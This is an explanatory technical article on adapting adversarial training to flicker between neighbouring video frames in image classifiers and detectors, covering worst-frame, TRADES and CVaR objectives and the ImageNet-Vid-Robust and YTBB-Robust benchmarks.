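# Adversarial-robustness training applied to natural changes between video frames

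## Classifiers that flicker on video, and training against the worst case

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a single picture. An object detector also draws a box around each object it labels. When either runs on a video, it processes each frame separately, and its prediction for the same object can change between nearby frames for no reason a viewer can see. Researchers call this flicker. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) shows a clip in which a detector labels a fox correctly in one frame and as a sheep in a nearby one.

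Flicker is still a practical problem, and engineers mostly correct it after the model has made its predictions. *Albireo* (2026) describes a system for running detectors on small devices near the camera. If the detector misses an object that it recently found with high confidence, the system keeps the object's box for at most two missed frames. Keeping boxes for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. Other teams average predictions over neighbouring frames, as in *An interpretable approach to automating the assessment of biofouling in video footage* (2025), which deals with marine growth on ships. Shankar and colleagues point out that averaging is much less effective on live video than on recorded video, and that it adds a delay. They cite a US accident investigation to support the claim that flickering classifications have reportedly led to fatal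 collisions of self-driving cars.

A network that gave steady predictions would need less repair. One way to train such a network is to adapt adversarial training, the standard defence against deliberate attacks. At each step, the training program looks for the version of an image on which the network does worst, and trains the network on that version. Researchers have since adapted this and related methods to the small natural changes between video frames.

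### Adversarial examples and the limit on pixels

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change should be too small for a person to notice, but Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) observe in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that this condition is hard to turn into a rule a computer can check. Most work therefore instead limits how much the pixels can change. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, by a chosen measure (the norm), stays below a fixed limit ε.

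A common norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with value 120 may take any value from 112 to 128, and every other pixel value may also change by up to 8, independently of the rest. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 such values, so the allowed set contains up to 17 to the power of 3,072 pictures. That is too many to try, so adversarial training needs a search method.

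### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower the average loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

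Here θ stands for the weights, n for the number of training images, xᵢ for one of those images, yᵢ for its correct label, δᵢ for a change to that image, S for the set of allowed changes and L for the loss. The maximum inside the sum, called the inner maximisation, is the search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. If the loss is small for that change, it is small for every allowed change. The formula is appealing because this guarantee covers a whole set of images, including ones that no attacker has yet tried.

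The settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, make the procedure concrete. They allowed a change of up to 8 per pixel value and searched in seven steps of size 2. The program first adds a random change within the limit to each image of a training batch. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by 2 in that direction. Any pixel that has left its permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted value. In symbols, for a single image x with label y, and with α for the step size and Π for this last correction (the projection), the update is

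$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Suppose the pixel with value 120 starts at 117 after the random change, and raising its value always increases the loss. The first five steps move it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, where it stays. This procedure is projected gradient ascent, although most papers call it projected gradient descent (PGD), because maximizing the loss is the same as minimizing its negative.

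The program changes the weights only after this search. It feeds the perturbed images to the network with their original labels, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes a small step that lowers the loss. This update doesn't use the unperturbed images. For the next batch, the program starts a new search against the updated network.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that a weight update computed at one perturbed image also lowers the maximum loss over all of them if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, so the evidence for the method is experimental. During training, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues also tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were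 close together with no outliers. An isolated image with a much higher loss could still exist, but gradient-based searches seem unlikely to find it.

Networks trained against a single large gradient step learned to resist only that step and remained vulnerable to the multi-step search. But small networks trained against a strong search ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. The repeated gradient computations also slow training down. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

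### Replacing the loss, or adding to it

The objective above throws out the ordinary loss and puts its worst case in its place. For video, the direct counterpart is the worst-frame loss, the highest training loss over a set of neighbouring frames. A second family of methods keeps the ordinary loss on the unmodified image and adds a consistency loss, a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for two versions of one input. The best-known example from adversarial research is TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues:

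$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left\{ L(f(X), Y) + \max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} L(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda \right\}$$

In this formula, E is the average over the data, f is the network, X is the original image, Y is its label, and X′ is a perturbed image within distance ε of X. The first term rewards correct answers on the original image. The second compares the network's outputs for X and X′ and does not use the label. The comparison is often a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) presents TRADES in that form.

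The training step resembles the previous one, but the search increases the disagreement between the outputs. It cannot start at the original image, because the disagreement there is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise. The weight update then lowers both terms at once. The second term needs no label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it too, as Zhang and colleagues note. This is convenient for video, where annotators often label only a fraction of the frames.

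An invented example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a network that knows only foxes and sheep gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a fox and 0.3 on the worst perturbed version. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it is about 0.11 on the original and 1.20 on the perturbed picture. The worst-case objective trains on the 1.20 alone. The consistency approach trains on the 0.11 plus a penalty for the disagreement between the two predictions, which as a KL divergence is about 0.79 before the division by λ. Now suppose the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.1 on both pictures. Both predictions are wrong, but the penalty is zero because they agree. A consistency loss is therefore not enough by itself, since only the ordinary loss can correct this mistake.

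The parameter λ sets the balance. A large λ gives nearly ordinary training, while a very small one makes agreement so important that a network can do best by giving the same output everywhere. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points on a line divided into stripes of length ε, where the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on the original points, but an adversary can always cause an error by moving a point into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that outputs "positive" everywhere is wrong half the time with or without an adversary, so it is better by the worst-case standard. The example depends on correct labels that change within the allowed distance. Correct labels in video rarely change within a third of a second, so this conflict should be absent from most video, although the collapse of small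 networks under a strong search suggests that limited capacity can also cause a trade-off.

### What changes between frames

A natural temporal perturbation is the change between frames that are fractions of a second, or at most a few seconds, apart in an unmodified video. Studies usually pick one frame, called the anchor frame, and use its neighbours to test or train the model. The frame window contains the frames within k steps before and after the anchor. At 30 frames per second, a window with k = 10 contains up to 20 neighbours and extends a third of a second in each direction. Original accuracy is the model's accuracy on the anchor frames alone. Worst-frame accuracy is stricter and counts a window as correct only if the model classifies every similar frame in it correctly.

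Several things change within such a window, often at the same time. Camera movement shifts or rescales the whole picture. The object can turn, change its posture, come closer or pass partly behind something else. Light varies as clouds pass or as the camera adjusts its exposure, and fast motion of the camera or the object blurs some frames but not others. Compression adds further changes. Shankar and colleagues explain that in the common mp4 format, some frames contain a complete picture, while others reuse pixel content from earlier frames or from both earlier and later ones, so two neighbouring frames can differ in quality even when the scene is still.

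Camera motion is the easiest of these to correct for, but it does not account for all the flicker. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examines drone footage with models that label every pixel. For one such model, an average of 30.25% of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames. After the researchers used depth and camera position to match the same points in the scene, the figure was still 26.24%.

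### Where the question came from

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) set off this line of work by showing that small changes to an image can cause a sudden drop in a convolutional network's score for the correct class. In its three examples, the change was a shift of one pixel, an increase in size of one pixel and, in a video, a barely visible change in an otter's posture. Many people had expected convolutional networks to ignore small shifts because they apply the same small filters at every position of an image.

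To find out how typical the shifts and rescalings were, Azulay and Weiss applied one-pixel changes to 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers. They fixed the change in advance instead of searching for one that would fool the network, as an attacker would, yet the top prediction changed in up to about 30% of cases. That figure is for pictures shrunk and placed on a larger background, a format not used in the networks' training. With crops of the kind used in training, the rate for three common networks was between 5% and 14%, which is lower but not negligible for a change that no person can see.

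Their explanation has two parts. First, convolutional networks discard positions from layer to layer, for instance by keeping every second one. If a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, the response survives when the eye falls on an even pixel and disappears when it falls on an odd one. The layers of the network from the otter example together keep about one position in 60 along each axis, so one would expect its output to stay exactly the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Second, data augmentation, which trains networks on randomly shifted and resized crops, did make them robust to small shifts, but mainly for pictures that resembled the training photographs, where the subject was usually large and central. Many frames of ordinary video are not so well composed, and are probably among the pictures on which the networks were most sensitive to shifts.

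Blurring and extra augmentation were not enough. When the network blurred before dropping positions, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time on the shrunken pictures. Extra augmentation helped mostly with the transformations it had included. Shifts had no effect on the predictions of a network that dropped no positions, but Azulay and Weiss considered the computation it required impractical for larger images.

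Their evidence on video was much weaker than their evidence on shifts. Shankar and colleagues call it anecdotal because it came from a small number of clips. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) add that the videos were handpicked. They also note that the networks had trained on ImageNet photographs, so some errors may reflect the move from photographs to video more than the small changes between frames.

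## What changes when a neighbouring frame replaces an attack

### One objective, two sets

The worst-case objective of adversarial training works with any set of allowed images. If A(x) stands for the set that belongs to image x, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x'\in A(x_i)} L(\theta,\, x',\, y_i)$$

For protection against pixel attacks, the set is a norm ball, which contains every image within distance ε of the original. For video, the original image is an anchor frame and the set is its frame window:

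$$A_{\text{ball}}(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}, \qquad A_{\text{window}}(x_t)=\{x_{t-k},\dots,x_t,\dots,x_{t+k}\}$$

The same substitution works for testing. Shankar and colleagues note that replacing the window of neighbouring frames with a norm ball turns worst-frame accuracy into the usual measure of robustness to attacks.

The two sets contain very different images. Nearly all the images in a ball look like the original with faint static over it, and no camera would record them. A window with k = 10 contains 21 recorded frames, including the anchor, and many of them probably lie outside the ball. If the camera pans by one pixel across the edge between a dark roof and a bright sky, some pixel values change by 100 or more, far above a typical ε of 8. Shankar and colleagues call it an open question whether even perfect robustness inside a ball would carry over to realistic distortions.

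The ball's size, ε, limits the change in pixel values equally for every image, while the window's size, k, limits only the time between frames. With the same k, a clip of a sleeping cat gives 21 near-copies and a clip of a motorcycle race gives frames that differ greatly. The window also cannot be made very large, because the object eventually leaves the picture and the worst frame shows something else.

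### The cost of finding the worst frame

In a window, the program runs all 21 frames through the network and trains on the one with the highest loss. This gives the exact maximum, which following gradients in a ball can only approximate, so one of the two conditions in Danskin's theorem holds. The search needs no step size, random restarts or gradients with respect to the pixels. Avoiding these gradients is useful for detectors, which often include steps that have no useful gradient, such as removing duplicate boxes.

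The exact search takes a lot of compute, though. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes twice as long as a forward pass, which only computes the output. Counting a forward pass as one unit, an ordinary training step has one of each and takes three units. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ten gradient steps. Together with the weight update, that makes eleven passes of each kind, or 33 units. A window of 21 frames needs 21 forward passes and one backward pass, or 23 units, which is about eight times as much as an ordinary step.

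The estimate for adversarial training agrees with measurements. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained networks, reports that one network took 3 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 30 seconds with adversarial training.

The comparison also depends on hardware. A graphics processor can handle the frames of a window in parallel because they do not depend on one another, whereas each gradient step has to wait for the one before. But the program must read and decode 21 frames for every training example. Searching only every third frame reduces the window to seven frames and the computation to nine units, but it may miss a flicker that lasts a single frame.

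### Wrong labels and the maximum

Keeping the original label is safe in a small ball, because a picture of a fox still shows a fox after each pixel value changes by up to 8. The label may not stay correct across a window of neighbouring frames, since a passing car may hide the fox or the fox may run out of the picture. When Shankar and colleagues had people check neighbouring frames against their anchors, about a fifth of the pairs failed.

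The maximum tends to select these frames. Suppose again that a network distinguishes only foxes and sheep, and that a sheep blocks the view in one frame of a window labelled "fox". If the network gives the correct animal a probability of 0.9 in every frame, its loss is 0.11 on each of the twenty frames that show the fox and 2.30 on the frame that shows the sheep. Worst-frame training therefore uses the sheep frame and pushes the network towards calling the sheep a fox. If the network improves and gives the correct animal a probability of 0.99, the losses become 0.01 and 4.61, so the gap between them grows.

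Even a low rate of labelling errors affects many windows. Suppose that 2% of frames carry a wrong label and that the errors are independent. The probability that all 21 frames in a window are labelled correctly is 0.98 to the power of 21, or about 65%, so about 35% of windows contain at least one wrong label. Ordinary training on single frames would use a wrong label in 2% of cases, while training on the worst frame in each window could do so in up to 35% once the model has learned the task fairly well. With windows of seven frames, the upper figure is 13%.

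Label errors in video are rarely independent, however. YouTube-BB, a large collection of YouTube clips, is labelled once per second, so anyone who needs labels for the frames in between has to copy them. Shankar and colleagues added missing labels to 834 (41%) of the 2,030 anchor frames they accepted from this collection before copying the labels to neighbouring frames. Without these corrections, each omission would have spread to the whole window.

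Clustering changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose that 2% of frames are still wrong, but in runs of r consecutive frames that lie far apart. A window of m frames then touches a run with a probability of about

$$0.02\cdot\frac{m+r-1}{r}$$

If errors come in runs of one second (30 frames), 3.3% of 21-frame windows contain at least one wrong frame. In a fifth of these windows every frame is wrong, so the errors would harm training on the average as much as training on the maximum. Using the maximum can therefore multiply the share of bad training examples by about 17 when errors are independent, but by less than two when they come in one-second runs.

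In their own experiment with worst-frame training, Shankar and colleagues used only frames whose recorded label matched the anchor's. This rule removes isolated labelling errors, where one frame's label differs from its neighbours'. It doesn't remove errors copied across frames, or frames where something hides the object, because their labels still match. Choosing the worst frame does the most harm when the object disappears for part of a window, which cannot be detected from the labels alone.

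### Changes that the camera did not record

A program can construct the norm ball around any image, but only frames of recorded video have real neighbours. ImageNet, for instance, consists of separate photographs, so anyone training on it this way has to imitate neighbours by shifting, rotating or blurring each picture.

Even where video is available, a window contains only the changes that happened in that fraction of a second. A network trained on daylight clips from hand-held phones learns about shaking and refocusing, but not about headlight glare or rain on the lens. It has to generalize to new kinds of change as well as to new scenes.

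Extending robustness to new images is hard even when the kind of change stays the same. In *PRBench*, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 74% of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 49% of the test images under the same type of attack.

In the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained one network on images with random uniform noise and another by adversarial training, then tested both with noise about four times as strong. Among images that each network classified correctly without noise, the noise-trained network was right 70% of the time under uniform noise and 49% under Gaussian noise, which was not in its training. The adversarially trained network was right 95% and 92% of the time. Training on worst-case changes therefore seems to give broader protection than training on random ones. But both kinds of noise alter each pixel independently, unlike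 glare or a turning head, so the result is weak evidence about video.

### Average, worst case or tail

An attacker who knows a network can choose an image on which it fails, however rare such images are. Video frames are not chosen to make the network fail, so it is less obvious that training should aim at the worst case.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, show that the average loss under random changes can be far lower than the loss under attack. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, random changes within a ball gave an average loss of 0.45, while an attack within the same ball found losses that averaged 18.1. The average under random changes is almost useless for predicting the loss under attack, and random changes would practically never produce the images the attack found. Rice and colleagues argue that people usually want something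 in between, because the worst case can overstate the importance of vanishingly small regions and the average can overlook small but important ones.

The worst case in a window of 21 frames is much less unusual than the worst case in a ball. It is a frame that actually occurred, and it makes up 4.8% of the window. Because losses are never negative, the highest loss can be at most 21 times the average, while a ball has no such limit. The objection that worst-case training uses a network's capacity on very rare events is therefore weaker for video, and wrong labels are a better reason to look for a milder target.

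The right training target depends on what a system does with its predictions. Estimating how much marine growth covers a ship's hull from hours of footage can tolerate scattered errors, so the average error is an appropriate target. If a single wrong frame can trigger emergency braking, the worst case matters. Many systems tolerate a few errors. *Albireo*, the detection system for small devices, for example, keeps a box for up to two missed frames, so its designers should worry about longer failures. A natural target for such a system is the tail, meaning the worst few frames of each window.

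Even a tail objective doesn't fit this case perfectly, because it ignores the order of the frames. Three scattered misses and three consecutive misses give the same value, but *Albireo* can bridge only the scattered ones.

### Objectives between the average and the maximum

The standard measure of a tail comes from finance. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share ρ of cases. For a window of m frames with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, the formula that Robey and colleagues use becomes

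$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}=\min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(\ell_j-\alpha,\,0)\right\}$$

Here α is a threshold, and only the part of each loss above it counts. The minimisation moves α to the edge of the tail. Setting ρ to 1 gives the average loss, and 1/m gives the maximum.

Suppose a window has 18 frames with a loss of 0.1, two with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 4. With ρ = 1/7, the tail is the worst three frames, and their average loss is 2. The formula gives the same answer. With α = 1, only the loss of 4 exceeds the threshold, by 3. Dividing that excess by ρm = 3 and adding α gives 2.

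Robey and colleagues instead aim for probabilistic robustness, which is defined by the lowest value that the loss exceeds in at most a share ρ of cases. In the example this value is 0.1, because the losses on the three worst frames don't affect it, however high they are. For accuracy, an image counts as correct if the network classifies at least a share 1 − ρ of its perturbed versions correctly. In a window of 21 frames, worst-frame accuracy is the special case where ρ is below 1/21, because every frame must then be classified correctly.

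This quantile is hard to optimise directly, so Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. For norm balls, their program draws random perturbations of each image, adjusts α in several small steps and then updates the weights using the losses above α. For a window, sorting 21 losses and averaging the top three would be enough. That would require backward passes for three frames and take 27 units of computation, compared with 23 for the maximum.

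Replacing the quantile with CVaR has a drawback when labels are unreliable. If the frame with a loss of 4 has a wrong label, it gets no weight in the update under the quantile but a third of the weight under CVaR.

Rice and colleagues move between the extremes with a q-norm instead, which raises each loss to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_j^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

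With q = 1 this is the average, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. An older alternative, the tilted loss, replaces the powers with exponentials and has a parameter t:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{t\ell_j}\right)$$

Robey and colleagues object that q and t are hard to choose because neither has a clear meaning, whereas ρ is the share of perturbations in the tail. The objectives compare as follows for the example window.

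| Objective | Value | Weight of the worst frame in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, ρ = 1/7 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Average | 0.37 | 5% |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 0.93 | 51% |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 1.34 | 68% |
| CVaR, ρ = 1/7 | 2.00 | 33% |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 100% |

All of these except the maximum depend on how likely each change is. Counting every frame of a window equally is convenient, but another camera or street would produce a different mix of changes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk for cases in which the distribution of changes is unknown.

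### Reported trade-offs

The experiments with these objectives used artificial changes to small images, so they show how the objectives behave but not how well they would work on video.

The q-norm is hard to compute over a norm ball because random sampling rarely finds the high losses that dominate it. The method of Rice and colleagues starts from random perturbations and gradually moves towards those with higher losses. At q = 1,000, it estimated the q-norm at 4.99 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.22 from plain random sampling. Random sampling underestimates the q-norm, so the higher figure is the better one. Training on such estimates improved robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but needed too much computation to be practical on CIFAR-10. Over a window, the q-norm is computed from a sum of 21 terms and needs no sampling.

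Rice and colleagues also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 cut the loss under attack from 18.1 to 1.4 but raised the average loss under random changes from 0.45 to 0.73. By contrast, training on random geometric changes reduced both the average loss, from 0.45 to 0.19, and the worst loss found, from 5.6 to 2.0. These changes were flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, changes in size of up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels. Camera motion resembles them more than it resembles pixel noise, so training to reduce the average loss may already help with part of the problem in video.

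Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy only slightly. They study two classes of points that form overlapping clouds in d dimensions, with random perturbations of length at most ε. Only movement along the line between the clouds can change the classification. A random perturbation spreads over all dimensions, so it moves a point along that line by only about ε divided by the square root of d. For a picture with 3,072 values, resisting 99% of perturbations is about as hard as resisting every perturbation of length up to 4% of ε. As d grows, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero if a fixed share ρ of perturbations, however small, is allowed to cause errors, but not if the classifier must resist every perturbation.

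This argument probably does not carry over to video. When a camera pans, all the pixels change together, and two numbers can describe the movement. Such a change does not spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, and it may well line up with the features that the network relies on.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, CVaR training kept accuracy on unmodified images at 93.8%, close to the 94.4% of ordinary training and well above the 84.4% of adversarial training. It also had the highest share of images classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. It gave no protection against deliberate attacks, under which accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training, but this trade-off would be acceptable for flicker.

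*PRBench* partly contradicts this. In its tests, adversarial training beat CVaR training on random perturbations too, and the paper cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. It also reports a possible inconsistency in the code of Robey and colleagues, which included images that the network misclassified even without noise, while *PRBench* excludes them.

Much of the disagreement comes from this choice. If one divides each result of Robey and colleagues by the network's accuracy on unmodified images, the ranking changes to that of *PRBench*. (The calculation assumes that a network which is right under 99% of perturbations is also right without one.)

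| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robey and colleagues, share of all images | The same, share of images correct without noise | *PRBench*, share of images correct without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial | 82.3% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% |

An adversarially trained network changes its correct predictions less often, but it starts with fewer of them. Worst-frame accuracy counts every window, so it corresponds to the first column of figures. *PRBench* therefore does not show that adversarial training is enough to produce correct and steady labels on video.

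The two studies also differ on how much computation CVaR training takes. Robey and colleagues describe it as needing considerably less than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* it took 61 seconds per pass through the data, twice as long as adversarial training. *PRBench* attributes this to the many random samples CVaR needs for each image. A hybrid method in the same comparison took 160 seconds. It trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors, so it targets broad failures instead of isolated ones. The closest equivalent in a window would be the longest unbroken run of misclassified frames, which a program could find with almost no extra computation.

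The most recent proposal reduces the influence of examples with extreme losses. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) search for adversarial examples with a noisy gradient method, then multiply each example's loss ℓ by a weight proportional to exp(−βℓ). They argue that this should also limit the damage from mislabelled data. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of their two networks kept 80.6% of its correct predictions under the strongest random noise, compared with 77.0% after standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%.

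It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. The paper suggests a β of 0.001, which gives an example with a loss of 5 only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of zero. Leaving out the weights lowered the larger network's accuracy by three percentage points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but made no difference to the smaller one. Such mild weighting would hardly protect a video classifier from wrong labels. A much larger β would, but the paper warns that training then concentrates on the easiest examples. A difficult frame and a wrong label can both produce a high loss, so the loss alone cannot distinguish them.

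## Measuring accuracy on the worst nearby frame

### Two collections of reviewed windows

Shankar and colleagues built two test sets from existing video collections to measure how often classifiers flicker, which a few selected clips can't show. ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from ImageNet-Vid, in which every frame is labeled for 30 object classes, and YTBB-Robust comes from YouTube-BB. From each video, they picked one anchor frame at random and took the ten frames before it and the ten after it as candidates.

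Fast motion can make neighbouring frames look very different, so four expert annotators compared every candidate with its anchor. They checked that both frames had the correct label and looked similar. They rejected pairs with a large movement, a large change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature of the object, such as a dog's face, that appeared in only one frame. The annotators saw one pair at a time, because people who look at a whole sequence can miss large changes. They then reviewed all rejected and doubtful pairs together, and a pair counted as similar only if a strict majority agreed.

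Of 71,660 pairs, 57,897 (81%) passed the review. They belong to 3,139 anchors, 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust, and the median anchor has 20 similar neighbours. Most of the rejected pairs probably belonged to anchors that were rejected entirely, for instance because they were blurry. In ImageNet-Vid, the accepted anchors kept an average of 19.0 neighbours, compared with 19.8 candidates per anchor before the review. This suggests that a frame within a third of a second of a clear, correctly labelled anchor rarely looks much different from it.

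Most of the tested networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, while the videos use 30 broad ones. WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, connects the two lists, so a network that names a breed of dog gets credit for "dog". If a frame contains several labelled objects, any of their labels counts as correct. To check this conversion, Shankar and colleagues trained one network directly on the broad classes. Its accuracy still fell from 61.0% on the anchors to 44.9% on the worst frames.

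### How strict the measure is

Let a₁ to a_N be the anchor frames, yᵢ the label of anchor aᵢ, and N_k(aᵢ) the set of accepted frames within k steps of it. The loss L₀/₁ is 1 if the network f gives a wrong label and 0 if it gives a correct one. Worst-frame accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{b\in N_k(a_i)} L_{0/1}\big(f(b),\,y_i\big)$$

The maximum is 1 if the network misclassifies any frame in the set, whereas a single error changes the average over frames much less. Suppose a network has an average accuracy of 99% and its errors are independent. The probability that it classifies all 21 frames of a window correctly is 0.99 to the power of 21, or about 81%. Longer windows give the network more chances to fail, so worst-frame accuracies are comparable only for the same k.

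This explains why an earlier study seemed to find a much smaller problem. Gu and colleagues measured how often a network that is right on the anchor is also right on one neighbour at a fixed distance, and the best classifiers lost only about 3% of accuracy within 0.3 seconds. For example, a network might classify the anchors of 100 windows correctly but misclassify 60 of their 2,000 neighbours (20 per window). Its average accuracy over single neighbours is then 97%. Its worst-frame accuracy is also 97% if the errors fill three windows completely, but 40% if they fall in 60 different windows.

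Real errors seem to be closer to the first case. If a network failed independently on 3% of neighbours, it would fail somewhere in 46% of windows with a correct anchor. The best network that Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned on YouTube-BB failed in only 9% of such windows. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and selections of frames, but it suggests that the frames a network gets wrong usually come in groups.

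The worst frame can also differ between networks. Shankar and colleagues repeated the test with one fixed neighbour per anchor, the frame that the most networks got wrong. Accuracy still dropped substantially, but by less than when each network was tested on its own worst frame. Evidently, some frames are hard for many networks, and other failures are specific to one network.

### A gap in every network

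Shankar and colleagues tested 47 classifiers, and all did worse on the worst frames than on the anchors. The table shows a selection of them. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are widely used convolutional networks with 50 and 152 layers, and ResNeXt-101 is a related design with 101 layers. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data. All figures are percentages, except the gaps, which are in percentage points.

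| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: original | Worst frame | Gap | YTBB-Robust: original | Worst frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, noise augmentation | 68.8 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 62.3 | 45.7 | 16.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 54.3 | 40.8 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 9.4 |
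| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 | 95.2 | 88.5 | 6.7 |

Fine-tuning on video made the networks much more accurate, partly because they learned the right classes and the look of video frames. However, it hardly changed the ResNet-50's gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. This fine-tuning minimized the average loss over frames. Shankar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the worst-frame loss, which narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy.

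Dissimilar frames could have caused the gap, so Shankar and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on the frames from before the human review. The gap was 16.2 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10.0 on YouTube-BB, compared with 14.6 and 8.2 after the review. (The paper prints the gaps after review as 14.4 and 8.9, which do not match its accuracy figures.) The review therefore reduced each gap by less than two points, and most of the failures occur on frames that people consider similar. The failures are spread over most classes, although a few, such as lions and monkeys, are particularly difficult.

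Frame rate made little difference to the accuracy gap. Most videos in ImageNet-Vid-Robust run at 25, 29 or 30 frames per second, and the ResNet-152's gaps for these groups were 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points.

Compression is harder to rule out. The gap was 14.4 points without the frames that store a complete picture, 12.2 without those that reuse content from both earlier and later frames, and 10.2 without those that reuse content only from earlier frames. Shankar and colleagues conclude that compression does not explain a significant part of the sensitivity. The fall from 14.6 to 10.2 is not trivial, but the lower figure comes from 415 anchors instead of 1,109, and windows with fewer frames would have a smaller gap anyway. Compression may well contribute to flicker, but most of the gap remains whichever type of frame is removed.

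Noise augmentation also tests whether compression artefacts cause most of the flicker. If they do, a network trained on such artefacts should be steadier. Shankar and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on images with one kind of artificial damage each, such as Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression. According to the preprint's appendix, the noise augmentation row in the table is for the network trained on JPEG compression. That network was more accurate than the ordinary one on both sets of anchors, but its gap was larger on both. None of the other versions had a gap below 15.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

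### Detectors lose the object's position as well

Shankar and colleagues scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. They replaced each anchor with the neighbour on which the detector scored lowest. They ran this test only on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, because YouTube-BB has boxes for just one frame per second.

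Faster R-CNN, a common detector that proposes regions of a picture and then classifies them, fell from 62.8 to 48.8 with a ResNet-50 inside it and from 63.1 to 50.6 with a ResNet-101. A third detector, R-FCN, fell from 79.4 to 63.7 on an older subset of the videos. Scored on their boxes alone, without class labels, the three detectors lost 12.4, 11.5 and 10.6 points respectively.

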